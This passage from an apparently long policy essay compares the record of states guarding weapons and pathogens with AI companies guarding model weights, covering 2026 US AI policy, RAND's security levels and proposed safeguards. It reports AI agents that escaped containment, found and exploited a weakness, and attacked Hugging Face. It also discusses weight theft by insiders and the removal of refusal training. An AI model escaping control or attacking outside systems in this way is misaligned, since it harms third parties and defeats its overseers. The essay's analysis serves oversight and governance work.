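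The known AI incidents are also the hardest kind to hide, because each affected somebody outside the company. Hugging Face could announce the attack without knowing who was behind it. If an employee copied a model's weights, or agents misbehaved only on the company's own network, there would be no outside victim to notice, just as nobody outside the CIA could have noticed Joshua Schulte copying its files.

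The two records also come from different kinds of evidence. Many American weapons accidents became public through the Freedom of Information Act, which does not apply to private companies. AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to publish, although courts and Congress can demand documents. But the AI list also includes failures as small as 20 unfinished visa applications, which no government would list as a serious accident.

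These figures therefore don't show whether companies or states disclose their failures faster. But the Hugging Face attack shows that a leading AI company can lose control of hundreds of agents and take a week to find out. People who cite the failures of states as a reason to leave AI with the companies have to take that into account.

### Where American policy stands

As of early December 2026, the AI companies still held their own models, and most of their safety arrangements with the federal government were voluntary. On 2 June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of the most capable models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Seventeen months earlier, he had revoked President Biden's AI order, which put requirements on developers. The new order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence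 Innovation and Security*, also set up a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies work together to find and fix software flaws.

Later that month, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its rules on autonomous weapons. He also told agencies to protect frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). This is close to the lighter version of the middle position, because the government helps guard models it does not own.

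On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control:

- Internal controls: it monitors what its models can do and keeps them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team: its staff check that the controls work.
- An outside auditor: an independent evaluator checks them too.
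- A board committee: independent directors receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is not legally enforceable. It does not create a government auditor or a common way to test models (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Each company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The signatories did accept that their commitments might later become law.

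On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI.

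According to MeriTalk, Clayton said on 17 October that the task force was considering whether to make companies report incidents. He cited the visa applications as a reason and said companies could not blame their agents' autonomy: "If your product does that, you are responsible." He described reporting as a way for companies and agencies to identify harms and respond together. If the reports went only to the government, officials would learn of failures sooner, but the public might not.

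In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate AI investigations and prosecutions. Other parts of the department may have to notify the task force before opening an investigation or bringing charges, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Much of the task force's stated purpose is to protect American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals.

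CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that administration officials and the accord's signatories agreed on at their 3 December meeting. By the end of 2026, each company should have its internal team and an outside auditor in place, and should announce how it will keep its models from entering other systems unexpectedly. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" for their board committees to have met by then. The companies will hire the auditors themselves. Federal officials relied too heavily on contractors' assurances at the Y-12 uranium plant, and they could repeat that mistake with AI companies if the auditors' access is limited or nobody outside the companies sees their findings.

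## Which lessons carry over from weapons to AI models

Model weights are easier to steal than a warhead and harder to get back, so the strongest part of the states' record, the absence of stolen warheads, carries over least to AI. Germs and hacking tools are closer comparisons. The cases of concealment apply to any state project, because they depended on what officials wanted to hide, regardless of what they were guarding.

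### Warheads, germs and weights

| Property | Warhead | Germ | Model weights | Closest case for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Needs rare material and a factory | Grows from a trace | Needs only a file transfer | NSA hacking tools |
| Noticing a theft | A count shows the gap | The stock can look untouched | The original stays in place | CIA hacking tools |
| Recall | Possible if someone finds it | Impossible once it spreads | Impossible once others have copies | EternalBlue |
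| Access | Small certified teams | Scientists who study it | Some researchers and engineers | Los Alamos |
| Acting alone | No | Some germs spread between people | Agents can carry out attacks | SARS in Beijing, 2004 |
| Public use | None | Research and vaccines | The companies' main business | Khan in Amsterdam |

A model's large file size can help protect it from theft over a network, but not from an insider who carries it out by hand. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive or two. Harold Martin, the NSA contractor, took home 25 times as much data. But if the machines holding the weights could send out only one megabyte per second, stealing them over a network would take 23 days, which would give the custodians time to notice.

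Microsoft could repair the flaw that EternalBlue used, but no single repair would disable a stolen model that can find new flaws. Defenders can only fix as many flaws as possible before others get a similar model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave roughly 50 organizations, including Microsoft and Apple, access to its Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that the model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model.

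Access to a model's weights is easier to limit than access to the bomb design was at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs could memorize the design, but nobody can memorize a trillion weights, and most staff can use a model without holding a copy. The ideas behind a model are harder to protect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's view that key ideas would leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, leaving rival teams close behind.

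Pathogens are the better guide to AI accidents. Virologists in Beijing wrongly believed they had killed the SARS virus, and OpenAI wrongly believed it had isolated the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But a virus escapes only if somebody leaves a gap, whereas the agents found a weakness and exploited it. Tests of AI containment therefore have to be designed for an opponent that looks for weaknesses, unlike laboratory safety rules.

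Unlike the weapons in these cases, AI models are also consumer products. The nearest parallel is Urenco's enrichment technology, which had a commercial use and passed through contractors such as Khan's employer. AI companies have far more customers than Urenco did, but those customers normally use a model over the internet and never receive its weights. Some companies publish their weights, which leaves nobody with custody of them.

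### Disputes over the nuclear comparison

The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons thinks surety is much easier for nuclear weapons than for AI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), she writes that AI companies make money by spreading their models quickly and widely, while states keep their warheads under guard. She uses the Hugging Face attack to show how hard it is to contain agents that keep trying to finish a task. She wants stricter test environments and strict limits on AI that improves itself, and thinks the public release of more capable models may have to wait.

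Part of the difference Gibbons describes comes from the companies' business rather than the technology. A government project that sold nothing could restrict access to its models much more tightly, though its agents could still break out of a test. Gibbons also trusts a president more than an AI executive with such decisions, because voters elect presidents and Congress can impeach them. She acknowledges doubts about how well those checks work in practice.

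A *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, which Minval carried in Russian translation, argues that the comparison makes the nuclear record look better than it is. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons within a decade, and today only nine do. But the essay attributes much of this restraint to pressure, force and cost. The United States pressured South Korea and Taiwan, Israel bombed sites in Iraq and Syria, and Sweden and Switzerland found the weapons too expensive. Countries that were determined enough, such as India and Pakistan, built them anyway. The essay also argues that luck helped prevent nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and fighters armed with nuclear weapons took off to escort it home.

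Most of this concerns treaties and deterrence, not theft, but it matters for a plan in which one country builds the most powerful AI and expects others to accept it. According to a study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, nuclear policy specialists LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

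Other critics reject the comparison altogether. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that policies modelled on those for nuclear technology don't make sense for AI because it has too many uses. Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of them did not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some borrowed concepts such as deterrence. Others used nuclear history to show that ambitious proposals can be taken seriously, or to work out which policies would fail for AI.

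That defence is fair but incomplete. One of the reviewed works points out that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Scholars who look only at nuclear history will therefore miss the closest precedent, the publication of the NSA's tools.

### RAND's security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND proposed five levels of security. At each level a company should be able to stop a stronger attacker:

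| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, at top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

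Higher security levels require fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access and more isolation from outside networks. Nevo and colleagues did not think anyone could reach level 5 yet. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites their finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing the weights.

AI companies have not claimed that they can stop every attacker. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard should stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. The CIA's Joshua Schulte would probably have counted as a sophisticated insider. In April 2025, Time reported that the consultancy Gladstone AI considered the leading American AI data centres vulnerable to Chinese espionage.

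A government could warn companies about planned attacks, check their staff against intelligence files and have its own hackers test their defences, all without owning the models.

Whether a single state project would be safer than several companies depends partly on how many companies there are and which models thieves want. Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance per year of having their model weights stolen. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company is robbed in a given year is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. A single project with a 40% annual risk, four times that of any one company, would still be slightly safer. But if thieves want only the best model, the relevant comparison is the 10% risk at the company that has it. A merged project would also hold every company's best ideas, so one theft would give away more.

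The 10% is only an illustration, and nobody has published a reliable figure. The record shows, most clearly at Los Alamos, that a single secret site does not protect against insiders. A state project would probably be better than today's companies at stopping outside hackers, but there is little reason to expect it to be much better at stopping its own staff.

### Safeguards and their AI versions

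Hastings-Woodhouse does not say whether the United States should centralize AI. She asks what a government project would need if it did. Drawing on interviews with experts, she proposes seven features:

- rules for passing warnings up to the project's leaders
- procedures for pausing development
- a board with binding authority
- internal audit and a separate team to monitor risk
- a division to track rival countries and plan for crises
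- work on ways to verify international agreements
- a plan for research that AI systems carry out themselves

Several of these resemble safeguards that worked, or were missing, in the weapons cases.

**Inspectors need to be independent of the builder.** Richard Shay was able to make the Navy fix its Polaris missile properly because he worked for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), not the Navy. The AEC had no independent inspector for its own bomb tests. The September accord lets AI companies hire their own auditors. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a stronger check, a board of technical experts with power from Congress to block the training of a new model. But the AEC's commissioners also got their authority from Congress, and a board that belongs to the project still needs someone outside to check it. Several of the works that Hatz reviews recommend a single external body for this, and some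 would let private auditors do routine checks while officials test the most dangerous abilities.

**Mandatory incident reports.** Sandia's engineers went decades without the full accident reports that Carl Carlson had requested in 1959. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but it would probably not bind a federal project. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever they increase a model's effective computing power by a set amount, and whenever the model shows an ability on a list drawn up in advance. The listed abilities should be well short of those that would trigger a pause.

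For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. But false warnings like NORAD's travel just as quickly as real ones, so an AI project would need to test for a dangerous ability a second time before acting on the first result.

Two-person rules protect American warheads, but Bruce Ivins could work alone with anthrax at night, and the NSA only partly carried out its own rule for data centres. In 2025 Anthropic began to require a second person's approval for access to its model weights. Software can enforce this more strictly than a guard can, by refusing every request until someone else approves it. The rule would also have to cover AI agents if they have permission to move files. A two-person rule still fails when everyone skips the same check, as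 the airmen at Minot did.

**Safety built into the device.** A stronglink would have protected the bomb at Goldsboro from stray current. No AI safeguard is yet as predictable. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who steals the weights can undo that with further training. Hardware locks might last longer. Hatz mentions a proposal for "Permissive Action Links for AI", named after the coded locks on nuclear weapons, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests building controls into AI chips. Neither would stop a thief who had chips without the controls.

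**Protected whistleblowers.** Frits Veerman lost his job after reporting Khan, and Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang for warning his friends. The California law also protects some AI employees who report catastrophic dangers. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel that must resolve complaints, not just record them, with a representative who speaks for employees and keeps their names secret. This might have helped Veerman, who made his first calls anonymously. To be protected, employees must now show a "substantial and specific danger". She would also consider requiring only a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

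**Limits on secrecy.** The AEC kept the plutonium injections secret partly because it feared lawsuits. A 2009 presidential order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but it is hard to enforce because outsiders cannot challenge a document they do not know exists. Hatz cites a study of early nuclear history which found that secrecy can also harm an organization's own deliberations and other countries' trust.

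Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, warnings about dangerous abilities go to the board, executive branch officials, the auditors and the risk team. The public would still depend on those people to disclose the warnings. A stronger rule would require every serious incident to be published by a set date, without details that would help a thief or an attacker.
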